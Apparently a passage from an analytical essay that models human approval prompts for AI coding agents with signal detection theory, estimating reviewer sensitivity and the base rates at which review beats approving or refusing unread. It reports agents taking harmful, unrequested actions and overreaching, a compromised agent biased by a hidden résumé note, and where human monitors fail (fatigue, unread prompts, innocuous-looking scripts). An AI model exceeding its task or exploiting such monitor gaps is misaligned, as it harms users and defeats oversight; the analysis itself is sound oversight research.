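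Dong and colleagues give an example in which opposite criteria produce about the same accuracy. On a test of whether to call a tool, the open language models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini score about equally, but gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, and Phi-3.5-mini often calls it when it shouldn't.

An approval rate can still be a warning if it is far from what the model predicts. Suppose a team believes that p is about 1% and L about 100 × B, and its reviewers approve 99.9% of actions. For d' = 1.5 the best approval rate is 77%, so either the team's estimates are wrong or the reviewers are too lenient, perhaps because they aren't reading what they approve.

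### When harmful actions are more or less varied

So far both curves have had the same spread. To relax this, put the acceptable actions' mean at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and let the harmful actions have mean m and standard deviation σ. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, give the best rule for bell curves with any means, spreads, base rates and payoffs. With a single measure of suspicion x, the reviewer should reject when

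x²/2 − (x − m)²/(2σ²) − ln σ > ln β*.

The left side is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If σ = 1, the squared terms cancel and there is one cut-off, as before. Otherwise the left side is a parabola, which generally crosses ln β* at two points:

x = [−m ± σ√(m² + 2(σ² − 1) × ln(σ × β*))] / (σ² − 1).

If harmful actions vary more than acceptable ones (σ > 1), the reviewer should reject actions above the upper cut-off or below the lower one, because extremely low suspicion is then more likely to come from a harmful action. If they vary less (σ < 1), the reviewer should reject only actions between the two cut-offs. When the quantity under the root is negative, the parabola never reaches ln β*, so the best rule is to reject everything if σ > 1 and approve everything if σ < 1.

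Comparing three reviewers at L = 100 × B shows how much this matters. Their ROC curves all have an area of 0.86, the same as for d' = 1.5. "Value" is the gain over approving everything.

| Spread of harmful actions σ | Best H and F at p = 1% | Value | Best H and F at p = 0.1% | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.29 | 0.61B | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.78 and 0.23 | 0.55B | 0.22 and 0.011 | 0.010B |
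| 1.5 | 0.72 and 0.15 | 0.57B | 0.39 and 0.010 | 0.029B |

The spread hardly matters at p = 1%, but it matters a lot at p = 0.1%, because the reviewer should then consider rejecting only the most alarming actions. With σ = 1.5, some harmful actions are blatant, and the reviewer can catch 39% of all harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With σ = 0.5, harmful actions all look moderately suspicious, and the most alarming prompts come mainly from unusual but legitimate work. No level of suspicion is then more than 5.1 times as likely for a harmful action as for an acceptable one. Since β* is about 10, this reviewer should never reject anything.

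Al-Labadi and colleagues give a more extreme example, using a diagnostic test whose ROC curve has an area of 0.99. If 2.5% of patients have the disease, the cut-off that minimises errors misses 39% of them. If 1% have it, the best rule is to declare everybody healthy, because no result on this test is more than 99 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, and 99 is the β* for a prevalence of 1% when both errors count equally. This cannot happen in the equal-variance normal model, where the likelihood ratio has no upper limit. That model can therefore overstate a reviewer's value when harm is rare.

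A wide spread of harmful actions creates the opposite problem when misses are very harmful. With σ = 1.5 and an area of 0.86, the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.15, however innocent an action looks. At p = 1% and L = 1,000 × B, β* is 0.099, so the reviewer should refuse everything, while the equal-variance reviewer would still approve 21% of actions.

The lower cut-off usually makes little difference. In the σ = 1.5 example at p = 1%, it lies 4.1 standard deviations below the average acceptable action, and only about 3 harmful actions in 100,000 fall below it. It becomes important when the harmful curve is much wider and the means are close together. Landy illustrates the unequal case with a signal curve three times as wide as the noise curve. With those widths and means one unit apart (m = 1), adding the lower cut-off raises the value from 0.37B to 0.51B at p = 1% and L = 100 × B.

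With the same curves, a reviewer who uses only one cut-off can do worse than chance. Once this reviewer rejects more than 69% of acceptable actions, they reject a smaller share of harmful ones, and the ROC curve dips below the diagonal. If harmful actions vary less than acceptable ones, the dip is at low false-alarm rates instead. For σ = 0.5 in the table, it covers rates below 0.9%, close to those a reviewer would otherwise choose when harm is rare. A reviewer who follows the likelihood ratio, which is the best rule, avoids the dip. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) shows that this rule's ROC curve is always concave, and a concave curve between the two corners cannot fall below the diagonal.

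Human reviewers probably don't have such dips. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) explains that a dip would mean a radiologist gave some images with disease lower ratings than images without it. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, cite Pan and Metz's observation that these dips do not appear when researchers fit curves to reliable data. This suggests that the dips mostly result from fitting bell curves to too few cases. An approval step could be an exception if someone is disguising harmful commands, since those commands may look more innocent than honest ones. Even so, a reviewer would need good evidence of such disguise before rejecting commands for looking too harmless.

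The relative spread is still worth measuring because of its effect at low base rates. Hillis and colleagues say that test results typically vary more among diseased patients than among healthy ones, which would correspond to σ > 1. This can be checked for a particular reviewer by plotting z(H) against z(F) at several criteria. The points should fall on a straight line with slope 1/σ. The two operating points in the National Academies' example give a slope of about 0.76, so the diseased group is roughly 1.3 times as spread out as the healthy one. Confidence ratings can provide several points without asking anyone to change their criterion because, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes, each rating level acts as its own criterion. An ordinary approval prompt records only "approve" or "reject", which gives one point, and the slope can't be determined from one point.

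## When it is better to approve or refuse without review

A user who turns off approval prompts approves every action without reading it. A user can also refuse every command of a certain type without reading it, by setting a deny rule or withholding the tool. Neither policy needs a reviewer, so a reviewer is only worth having if the results are better than under either policy.

### Free review loses only if the criterion is wrong

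Leave out the review cost k for now. With the criterion at c, the gain over approving everything is

V(c) = p × H(c) × L − (1 − p) × F(c) × B.

Suppose the reviewer raises c without limit. H and F both fall to 0, and V(c) approaches 0, which is the value of approving everything. If the reviewer lowers c without limit instead, H and F both rise to 1, and V(c) approaches pL − (1 − p)B, the value of refusing everything. The two free policies are therefore the two ends of the ROC curve, and the best point on a curve cannot be worse than its ends:

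max V(c) ≥ the larger of 0 and pL − (1 − p)B.

So free review with the best criterion never does worse than the better default. The proof requires only that the reviewer can approve everything or refuse everything, so it holds for curves of any shape. With equal-variance bell curves and any d' above 0, the reviewer does strictly better than both defaults, because some actions always look suspicious enough to reject and others innocent enough to approve. With other curves, the reviewer can sometimes only match the better default. For example, the earlier reviewer with σ = 0.5 should never reject anything at p = 0.1%, so review does no better than approving everything.

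Within the model, an approval step does worse than approving or refusing without review only if review costs more than it can yield or the reviewer has put the criterion in the wrong place. Both can happen at once. At p = 0.1%, L = 100 × B and k = 0.02B, the standard reviewer with the criterion at the midpoint loses 0.17B per action. Moving to the best criterion would recover 0.16B of that. The remaining 0.01B is the amount by which the review cost exceeds the most this reviewer's judgment can yield, so no criterion can recover it.

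Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows how to detect a misplaced criterion from outcomes in clinical models that select patients for treatment. Applied to an approval step, the result is that free review beats approving everything only if the harmful share of the *rejected* actions is above the break-even point B/(L + B), and beats refusing everything only if the harmful share of the *approved* actions is below it. At p = 0.1%, the midpoint reviewer rejects too readily, because only 0.34% of the rejected actions are harmful and the break-even point is 0.99%. At p = 5%, the same reviewer approves too readily, because 1.5% of the approved actions are harmful, which is above the break-even point.

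One of Hoessly's examples is a model that predicts patients' risk from only their age and blood pressure. At treatment thresholds between about 10% and 23%, it does worse than treating everybody, because the patients it would leave untreated have an observed risk above the threshold. Hoessly points out that this kind of fault is often easy to correct by recalibrating the model, whereas telling patients apart better usually requires new predictors or a new model. Similarly, a reviewer's criterion is often easier to correct than their sensitivity.

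### The review band

The earlier examples set B at one minute, so a review cost of k = 0.02B would be only 1.2 seconds, too short to read much. If B is instead $10, or ten minutes of a developer paid $60 an hour, then L is $1,000 and k is 20 cents, which pays for 12 seconds of reading at the same wage.

It is easiest to compare the three policies by what each loses relative to a free reviewer who never makes a mistake:

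- approve unread: pL
- refuse unread: (1 − p)B
- review: p(1 − H)L + (1 − p)FB + k

For the standard reviewer with the criterion at the midpoint (H = 0.773, F = 0.227), the losses per action are:

| Base rate p | Approve unread | Review | Refuse unread | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10B | 0.27B | 1.00B | Approve unread |
| 0.5% | 0.50B | 0.36B | 1.00B | Review |
| 1% | 1.00B | 0.47B | 0.99B | Review |
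| 3% | 3.00B | 0.92B | 0.97B | Review |
| 5% | 5.00B | 1.37B | 0.95B | Refuse unread |

Review wins only in the middle. To find where it starts to win, set the loss from approving unread equal to the loss from review:

pL = p(1 − H)L + (1 − p)FB + k.

Subtracting p(1 − H)L from both sides leaves pHL = (1 − p)FB + k, and collecting the terms in p gives the lower end of the review band:

**p_low = (FB + k) / (HL + FB).**

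The upper end is where refusing unread becomes as good as review, so (1 − p)B = p(1 − H)L + (1 − p)FB + k. Rearranged in the same way, this gives

**p_high = [(1 − F)B − k] / [(1 − F)B + (1 − H)L].**

In the running example, the lower end is 0.247/77.6, or about 0.3%, and the upper end is 0.753/23.4, or about 3.2%. It is better to run actions unread if fewer than about one in 300 is harmful, and to refuse them unread if more than about one in 31 is.

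A higher k narrows the band from both sides. If B is $1, the same 12 seconds of reading cost 0.2B, and with L still at 100 × B the band runs from 0.55% to 2.4%. A higher L moves the whole band down. At L = 1,000 × B and k = 0.02B, it runs from about 0.03% to 0.33%, so if an agent's actions are harmful 1% of the time, refusing them unread is better than having this reviewer check them.

The band can also be stated as a range for the loss L, which has an upper limit as well as a lower one, unlike the earlier break-even loss L*. At p = 1%, review by the standard reviewer is worthwhile if L is between about 32 and 330 times B, or between $320 and $3,300 when B is $10.

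The upper end is less reliable than the lower one because the loss from refusing everything may be more than B per action. After a single rejection the agent can often find another route, but if the user refuses that too, the task may fail. If refusing everything triples the loss per refused action, while the loss from an occasional rejection by the reviewer is still B, the upper end rises from 3.2% to about 11%.

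### The same thresholds in medicine

Doctors face the same three choices: withhold treatment, treat straight away, or order a test and treat only if it is positive. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two probabilities of disease that separate these choices. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two the doctor should test. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

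Treating a patient corresponds to rejecting an action, since both are responses to a suspected problem. The benefit of treating a sick patient is L, the harm of treating a healthy one is B, and the cost and risk of the test are k. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the thresholds in a form that matches p_low and p_high term by term. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) derives them as above, by equating the expected costs of the strategies two at a time.

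Böttcher and Felder trace the expression pHL − (1 − p)FB to Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it in 1884 for the average profit from predicting tornadoes. Peirce considered only cases where the danger is improbable and the default is to do nothing, so he had no counterpart to the upper threshold.

Malaria shows why the upper threshold matters. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that the disease can kill young children and that treatment is fairly cheap, so where malaria is endemic and no test is available, a fever alone justifies treating a child. A clinician who has a rapid test should use it only if the result could change the treatment. Asking a user to approve a type of command that they should block anyway is like testing a child who should get the drug regardless of the result.

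The medical formulas assume that a test has one fixed pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, objects that many tests produce a continuous reading, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Using a single cut-off makes the range of probabilities in which testing seems worthwhile too narrow, which leads doctors to test too little.

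The same objection applies to the band of 0.3% to 3.2%, which assumes that the reviewer keeps the criterion at the midpoint whatever the base rate. A reviewer with the same sensitivity who uses the best criterion for each base rate can do better at both ends, and at k = 0.02B the band widens to 0.14% to 23%. A team that measures its reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates once and puts them into the formulas gets the narrow band. This band is correct for reviewers who won't adjust their criterion, but it underestimates what they could do if they did.

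The 23% depends heavily on the tails of the bell curves, though. To be useful at that base rate, a reviewer must let through the most innocent-looking 6% of acceptable actions while missing only about one harmful action in 800. If harmful actions vary more than acceptable ones (σ = 1.5, as earlier), no action looks innocent enough to approve at that base rate, and even free review has practically no advantage over blanket refusal above a base rate of about 6%. With σ = 0.5, even free review is worthless below a base rate of about 0.2%, because no action looks harmful enough to refuse.

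### Why the band closes

With free review, the two ends have a simple form in odds (harmful actions per acceptable one). The break-even odds are B/L. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the two medical thresholds as the single treatment threshold reweighted by the test's likelihood ratios, and here this means that

lower odds = (B/L) × F/H  and  upper odds = (B/L) × (1 − F)/(1 − H).

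For the standard reviewer, H/F and (1 − F)/(1 − H) are both 3.4, so the free band extends from the break-even odds divided by 3.4 to the break-even odds multiplied by 3.4. As sensitivity falls, H and F approach each other and both ratios approach 1, so the band narrows toward the break-even odds, B/L. These odds correspond to a base rate of B/(B + L), at which approving and refusing without review are equally good.

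With k above zero, the band closes at the same base rate but before sensitivity reaches zero. These are the bands for k = 0.02B and L = 100 × B:

| Sensitivity d' | Band with the criterion at the midpoint | Band with the best criterion at each base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09% to 12% | 0.04% to 88% |
| 2 | 0.21% to 4.9% | 0.08% to 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.32% to 3.2% | 0.14% to 23% |
| 1 | 0.47% to 2.1% | 0.26% to 6.8% |
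| 0.5 | 0.70% to 1.4% | 0.54% to 2.1% |

The upper ends for the most sensitive reviewers are the least trustworthy entries, since they rely on the same extreme tails as the 23%.

At p = B/(B + L), the gain from review over either default is

(H − F) × LB/(L + B) − k.

Böttcher and Felder show that the net benefit of a medical test also peaks at this point. For the standard reviewer, the gain there is 0.54B − k, so if k is more than 0.54B, having this reviewer read prompts is not worthwhile at any base rate. The limit on k is $5.41, or more than five minutes of reading, when B is $10, and 32 seconds when B is one minute.

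### The least sensitivity worth paying for

The same expression shows how good a reviewer has to be. At p = B/(B + L), the likelihood-ratio criterion β* is 1, so the midpoint is the best criterion and H − F equals 2Φ(d'/2) − 1. Setting the gain to zero and solving for d' gives

d'_min = 2 × z[1/2 + k(L + B)/(2LB)].

For k = 0.02B and L = 100 × B, this is only 0.05. A reviewer that weak is barely better than a coin flip, but at this base rate deciding by coin flip would do no harm on average, so even a slight ability to tell actions apart is enough to justify a cost of 20 cents.

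In other cases, the reviewer must first overcome the advantage of the better default. No equally simple formula gives the required d', but you can find it by substituting the best criterion, c* = ln β*/d', into the expression for the gain over the better default and raising d' until the gain equals k. The table shows the results for 12 seconds and two minutes of reading, with B at $10 and L at $1,000.

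| Base rate p | Least d' for 12 seconds (k = 0.02B) | Least d' for two minutes (k = 0.2B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | none is enough | none is enough |
| 0.05% | 2.6 | none is enough |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | none is enough |
| 0.5% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.99% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 3% | 0.7 | 1.3 |

"None is enough" means that k exceeds what even a perfect reviewer could add. At p = 0.01%, for example, the harm averages 10 cents per action, which is less than the 20 cents that 12 seconds of reading costs.

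For the standard reviewer at p = 0.1%, review with the best criterion is worth about 0.010B per action, or 10 cents, which pays for six seconds of the reviewer's time. A reviewer who spends 12 seconds on each of 1,000 actions costs $200 and saves about $100.

Reading faster saves time but probably lowers sensitivity. At this base rate, review is worthwhile if the reviewer can reach a d' of 1.5 in six seconds or 1.8 in twelve. A reviewer might manage that for a short command with a clear description, but not for a 300-line script. Someone who approves such a script after six seconds has a d' closer to 0. A better display of what a command will do may both raise d' and reduce the reading time.

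### What a perfect-reviewer model gets wrong

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simpler rule for placing human approval. If we ignore how errors spread, their rule is to review every action when the expected harm without review is greater than the cost of review, and to review none otherwise. In the notation used here, the condition for review is pL > k.

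In their model, a reviewed action costs only k. The reviewer blocks every harmful action and no good ones, so H = 1 and F = 0. Putting those values into the two formulas gives a review band from k/L to 1 − k/B. In the running example, that is 0.02% to 98%, compared with 0.3% to 3.2% for the standard reviewer with the criterion at the midpoint.

At the low end, the rule recommends review far too often. A fallible reviewer is worth paying only if

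pL > [k + (1 − p)FB]/H.

When harmful actions are rare, the right side is about 0.32B for the standard reviewer, sixteen times the review cost of 0.02B. Most of that comes from false alarms rather than the reviewer's time. At p = 0.1%, the expected harm is 0.1B, five times the review cost, so under Darapaneni and colleagues' rule the action should be reviewed. But at that base rate, review by the standard reviewer is worse than approving without review, even with the best criterion.

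When the stakes are high, refusing every action unread can be better than having a fallible person review them all. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that a high-stakes agent should have no autonomy and that a person should review everything it does, but the only alternative they consider is running an action unread. Their conclusion is nearly always right for a perfect reviewer. But if 5% of actions are harmful, the standard reviewer at the midpoint lets through so many of them that refusing all actions unread loses less, at 0.95B per action instead of 1.37B. A more dangerous agent therefore needs a better reviewer before reviewing every action is a safe policy.

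Darapaneni and colleagues' full model also includes the way errors spread when later unreviewed actions build on them, which the single-action model here leaves out. This spread can justify review even when review costs more than the harm from one isolated action. When that harm is 80% of the review cost, the best policy at their illustrative rate of spread reviews 92% of actions. Including spread doesn't justify the assumption about reviewers, though, because a harmful action that a reviewer approves by mistake can spread in the same way. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters.

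Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, partly models a fallible reviewer. Software reads a figure from a document, and the user either accepts it or pays k for a person to check it. A checked figure still has probability r of being wrong, and a wrong figure causes a loss of L. Checking is better than accepting if the figure's original probability of being wrong exceeds r + k/L. If r + k/L is 1 or more, checking is never better.

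Lonkar's rule is simple and may suit document checking, where a clerk leaves a wrong figure either by missing a mistake or by introducing one. At an approval step, a miss loses L and a false alarm loses only B, and how often each occurs depends on the base rate. The rule reproduces p_low only if r is replaced with p(1 − H) + (1 − p)FB/L, which is about 0.45% for the standard reviewer at p = 1%. It also has no equivalent of refusing without review, so it has a lower threshold but no upper one.

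Sometimes a reviewer is close to perfect, and it is then enough to compare harm with review cost. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment with 540 Claude Code sessions in which AI reviewers checked AI drafts containing planted errors. When the experimenter told them the true error rate, almost every reviewer checked either nothing or everything, and they switched near the break-even point implied by the figures in the prompt. At an error rate of 5%, where a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it lost an expected 30 minutes, 54% of the reviewers checked every line. The reviewers found every planted error in the text they checked. They seem to have located the lower end of the band quite well, but in this task looking was enough to find an error. It is often harder to tell whether a shell command does what the user intended, and the experiment did not test people.

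### A separate policy for each type of action

The analysis so far uses one base rate for all of the agent's actions. In practice, the user can often distinguish some types of action before anyone reads them and choose the best policy for each. For example, Claude Code's manual mode lets file reads run but stops shell commands.

Suppose one action in ten changes a shared server and 2% of those are harmful, while only 0.01% of the rest are. The average base rate is about 0.21%, which is below the band for the standard reviewer at the midpoint, so reviewing everything loses about 0.08B per action compared with approving everything. The 2% rate for server changes is inside the band, and reviewing only those changes saves 1.30B on each, or 0.13B averaged over all actions. If B is $10, reviewing everything loses about 80 cents per action, while reviewing only server changes gains $1.30 per action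 and gives the reviewer a tenth as much to read.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally sensitive within each group. If the reviewer's d' of 1.5 came mostly from knowing that server changes are riskier than file edits, that knowledge won't help distinguish one server change from another, and d' among the server changes alone could be much lower. A team that sorts its agent's actions should therefore measure its reviewers' sensitivity on the types of action they will still review.

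Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend a different level of autonomy for each class of action. They add that the law can require human review of some decisions, such as those with legal effects on a person, whatever the review costs. Review is then mandatory, but the band still shows whether the available reviewer is good enough for review to do more good than harm.

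## Estimating the model from a real approval prompt

The reviewers so far have been hypothetical. Fitting the model to a real reviewer requires a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, ideally from the same people answering the same kind of prompt. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 measured the hit rate, and the company's usage figures give a rough idea of the false-alarm rate.

### One dangerous command per session

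Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. 143 testers rejected the command, a hit rate of 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, a language model that allows or blocks commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

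Anthropic did not publish how often the same testers rejected ordinary prompts, so F is missing. The nearest substitute is the rejection rate in everyday use, which was 3% in the August post and 7% in Anthropic's post from earlier in the year. Both rates include rejections of harmful commands, but these have little effect on the estimate. Even if 5% of everyday prompts were harmful and users rejected 13.6% of them, an overall rejection rate of 3% would still imply an F of 2.4%.

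### A sensitivity of about 0.8

With H = 0.136 and F = 0.03,

d' = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

c = −[z(0.136) + z(0.03)]/2 = (1.10 + 1.88)/2 = 1.49.

The testers' sensitivity was therefore about half the standard reviewer's 1.5. Given one dangerous and one ordinary command, a reviewer with this sensitivity would find the dangerous one more suspicious 71% of the time, compared with 86% for the standard reviewer. The criterion is also very high, since this reviewer rejects a command only if it looks at least 1.1 standard deviations more suspicious than the average *dangerous* command.

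The borrowed F matters more than anything else in the estimate:

| Assumed F | d' | c | H/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 7% | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The sampling error in the hit rate is small by comparison. With 1,053 testers, the 95% interval for H is about 11.6% to 15.8%, which puts d' between 0.7 and 0.9 if F is 3%.

The testers' own F may well have been below 3%. People reject prompts for reasons other than danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A tester working on someone else's project probably has fewer opinions about where the work should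 go, and so less reason to reject a prompt.

The everyday figure also comes from a filtered set of prompts. According to Anthropic, about half of active Claude Code command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If those rules mostly remove prompts for routine commands, the remaining prompts are more doubtful than average and users reject a larger share of them. That again suggests a lower F for testers without such rules, though some users' rules are so broad that they remove prompts for doubtful commands too. I think a d' between 0.8 and 1.2 is more likely than one between 0.4 and 0.8, but we would need the testers' own rejection rate to know.

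### Why the testers caught fewer commands later on

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. One might conclude that they became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. The data fit that explanation, but they fit a change of criterion equally well:

| | d' early | d' late | F early | F late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers became less sensitive | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3% | 3% |
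| Testers became more lenient | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4% | 1% |

In the first row, tired testers can hardly distinguish dangerous commands from ordinary ones, but they reject ordinary ones as often as before. In the second, they distinguish the two as well as before, but only reject a command when they are much more suspicious of it. Tired testers might also read fewer prompts, which would shrink H and F by the same factor, so that an F of 3% would fall to 0.9%. This result is close to the second row, so an experiment would need a lot of data to tell them apart.

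The rate at which testers rejected ordinary prompts late in a session would rule out either the first explanation or the other two. If it stayed at 3%, they lost sensitivity. If it fell to about 1%, they became more lenient or stopped reading.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who answered 50 prompts may click faster than others, or may have had tasks that generated many dull commands, and some of the drop from 17% to 5% could reflect these differences. But the drop is large enough that time in the session probably contributed too.

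### What the testers had to lose

The experiment probably understates how often people would catch such a command in their own projects. A tester loses nothing by approving a command that deletes someone else's database, while rejecting it may prolong the session. In the model's terms, L is close to zero for the person answering the prompt and B is not, so the best criterion is to approve everything. The testers' c of 1.5 therefore partly reflects their incentives. Their d' would be more likely to apply to real work if they had all read the prompts, but people with nothing at stake have little reason to read them.

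Developers describe this kind of adjustment. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. Participants' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, and the environment the agent was running in. A user who approves a reckless command in a throwaway environment may be behaving sensibly.

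Other features of the experiment raise the hit rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many of the harmful commands in Anthropic's incident log look like reasonable attempts to finish the task. Since only the text of the prompt changed, the planted command may also have had little to do with what the agent was doing, and an attentive tester could have noticed the mismatch.

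Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. So manual approval fails to stop some harmful actions in people's own projects too. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work. The comparison also leaves out the harmful actions that users stopped, so it can't provide a hit rate.

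Anthropic was studying its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, asked for more independent confirmation of the post's separate results on prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent), and the same request is reasonable here. Still, only a very large bias could have reduced a good hit rate to 13.6%.

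### How costly a harmful command has to be

With a review cost, the break-even loss is

L* = [(1 − p)FB + k]/(pH).

H is from the experiment and F is the borrowed 3%. The other three inputs are assumptions. Let one command in 1,000 be harmful, and let a needless rejection cost $2 and a review 10 cents, which are two minutes and six seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour. Then

L* = (0.999 × 0.03 × $2 + $0.10)/(0.001 × 0.136) ≈ $1,200.

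So the prompts are better than no prompts only if rejecting a harmful command prevents more than about $1,200 of damage on average. The branch deletion in the earlier example, at 100 minutes of work, comes to $100. A leaked production password could easily cost far more than $1,200, and a few very expensive commands can dominate the average.

L has an upper limit here too: above about $2,100, refusing every command unread is better than review. The table changes one input at a time:

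| Change | Review beats approving unread if L is above | Refusing unread beats review if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 | $2,100 |
| p = 1% | $120 | $210 |
| p = 0.01% | $12,000 | $21,000 |
| B = $0.50 | $850 | $440 |
| B = $10 | $2,900 | $11,000 |
| k = $0.02 | $590 | $2,200 |
| k = $0.50 | $4,100 | $1,700 |
| F = 1% | $880 | $2,200 |
| F = 7% | $1,800 | $2,000 |

The base rate has by far the largest effect, and it is also the input we know least about. In the rows for B = $0.50 and k = $0.50, the second figure is lower than the first, so review is never the best of the three policies. With this reviewer, review can be the best policy only if it costs less than about (H − F) × B, which is 21 cents when B is $2, and thirteen seconds per prompt costs more than that.

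The second column deserves less weight than the first, because refusing everything probably costs more than $2 per command. A user with much to lose could also give the agent a copy of the data to work on.

Later prompts are harder to justify than early ones, whether catches fell because the testers lost sensitivity or because they became more lenient. Either way, the break-even loss rises by a factor of two or three. Early in a session, with H at 17%, it is $940 if F is 3% and about $1,100 if F is 4%. After 50 prompts, it is $3,200 if the testers lost sensitivity and about $2,300 if they became more lenient.

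### People who were looking for trouble

Independent experiments have found much higher hit rates. In a preregistered study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. In one version, 34 participants had to approve or reject every action. They rejected 60% of the actions that went beyond the tasks (142 of 238) and 6% of the necessary ones.

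This experiment measured both rates on the same people, which Anthropic's did not. Those rates give a d' of 1.8 and a c of 0.7, so these participants were more sensitive and stricter than Anthropic's testers seem to have been. The participants spent about eight seconds on each action, close to the six seconds assumed above for k.

The average combines actions with very different approval rates. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few people would mind. Only seven allowed the public post. d' would be 0.4 if the airport call were the only type of harmful action, and 2.4 if the public post were. Counting the call as harmful is debatable, because Yan asked whether an action went beyond the task, which is not quite the same as whether someone should have stopped it.

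A less formal source, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* from scalex.dev, has far more data. It describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of clearly dangerous ones.

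The players were probably better at telling safe commands from threats, as well as more suspicious. A reviewer with a d' of 0.8 who caught 88% of threats would have to reject about two-thirds of safe commands. Players rejected two safe commands, switching to an internal source of software packages and deleting old build files, 59% and 45% of the time. But scalex.dev picked these out as problem cases, and the rate over all safe commands was presumably lower.

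The players had good reason to read each command, because about a third of the commands were threats and finding them was the point of the game. Suppose that Anthropic's testers also caught 88% of the planted commands they read, and that they approved every prompt they didn't read. An H of 13.6% would then mean that they read about 15% of the prompts, and an F of 3% would mean that they rejected about 20% of the ordinary prompts they read. Their d' on the prompts they read would be about 2, close to the 1.8 in Yan's experiment.

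This reconstruction is speculative because it combines two groups of people and two sets of commands. But I find it more believable than professional testers reading a clearly dangerous command and thinking it looks fine six times out of seven. Developers also admit to skipping the reading. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review the code an agent writes. These answers are self-reported, and the sample was not designed to be representative.

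The game also shows how much sensitivity depends on the command. Players approved one dangerous command, "npm run analyze", 64.7% of the time. It runs a script stored in the project, and the log above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside address. Because the same players judged both types of threat against the same safe commands, z(F) cancels in the difference between the two d' values, which is z(0.883) − z(0.353), or about 1.6. A reviewer can therefore be excellent at spotting blatant deletion but poor at spotting a harmful script with a familiar name.

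Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, found an even lower detection rate than Anthropic did. They gave 303 participants realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, such as choosing a job candidate when a hidden note in a résumé had biased the agent's advice. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. The task differs from an approval prompt because participants weren't asked to approve a particular action, and a hit rate alone isn't enough to calculate d'. But the result suggests that people miss most threats when they are busy with a task and nobody has told them to look for threats.

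### The same classifier on harder cases

The sensitivity of classifiers also varies. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the harmful ones, which gives a d' of 3.6 and a c of 0.85. With only 52 harmful cases, the 95% interval for d' is about 3.2 to 4.0, which is still far above the figures for people.

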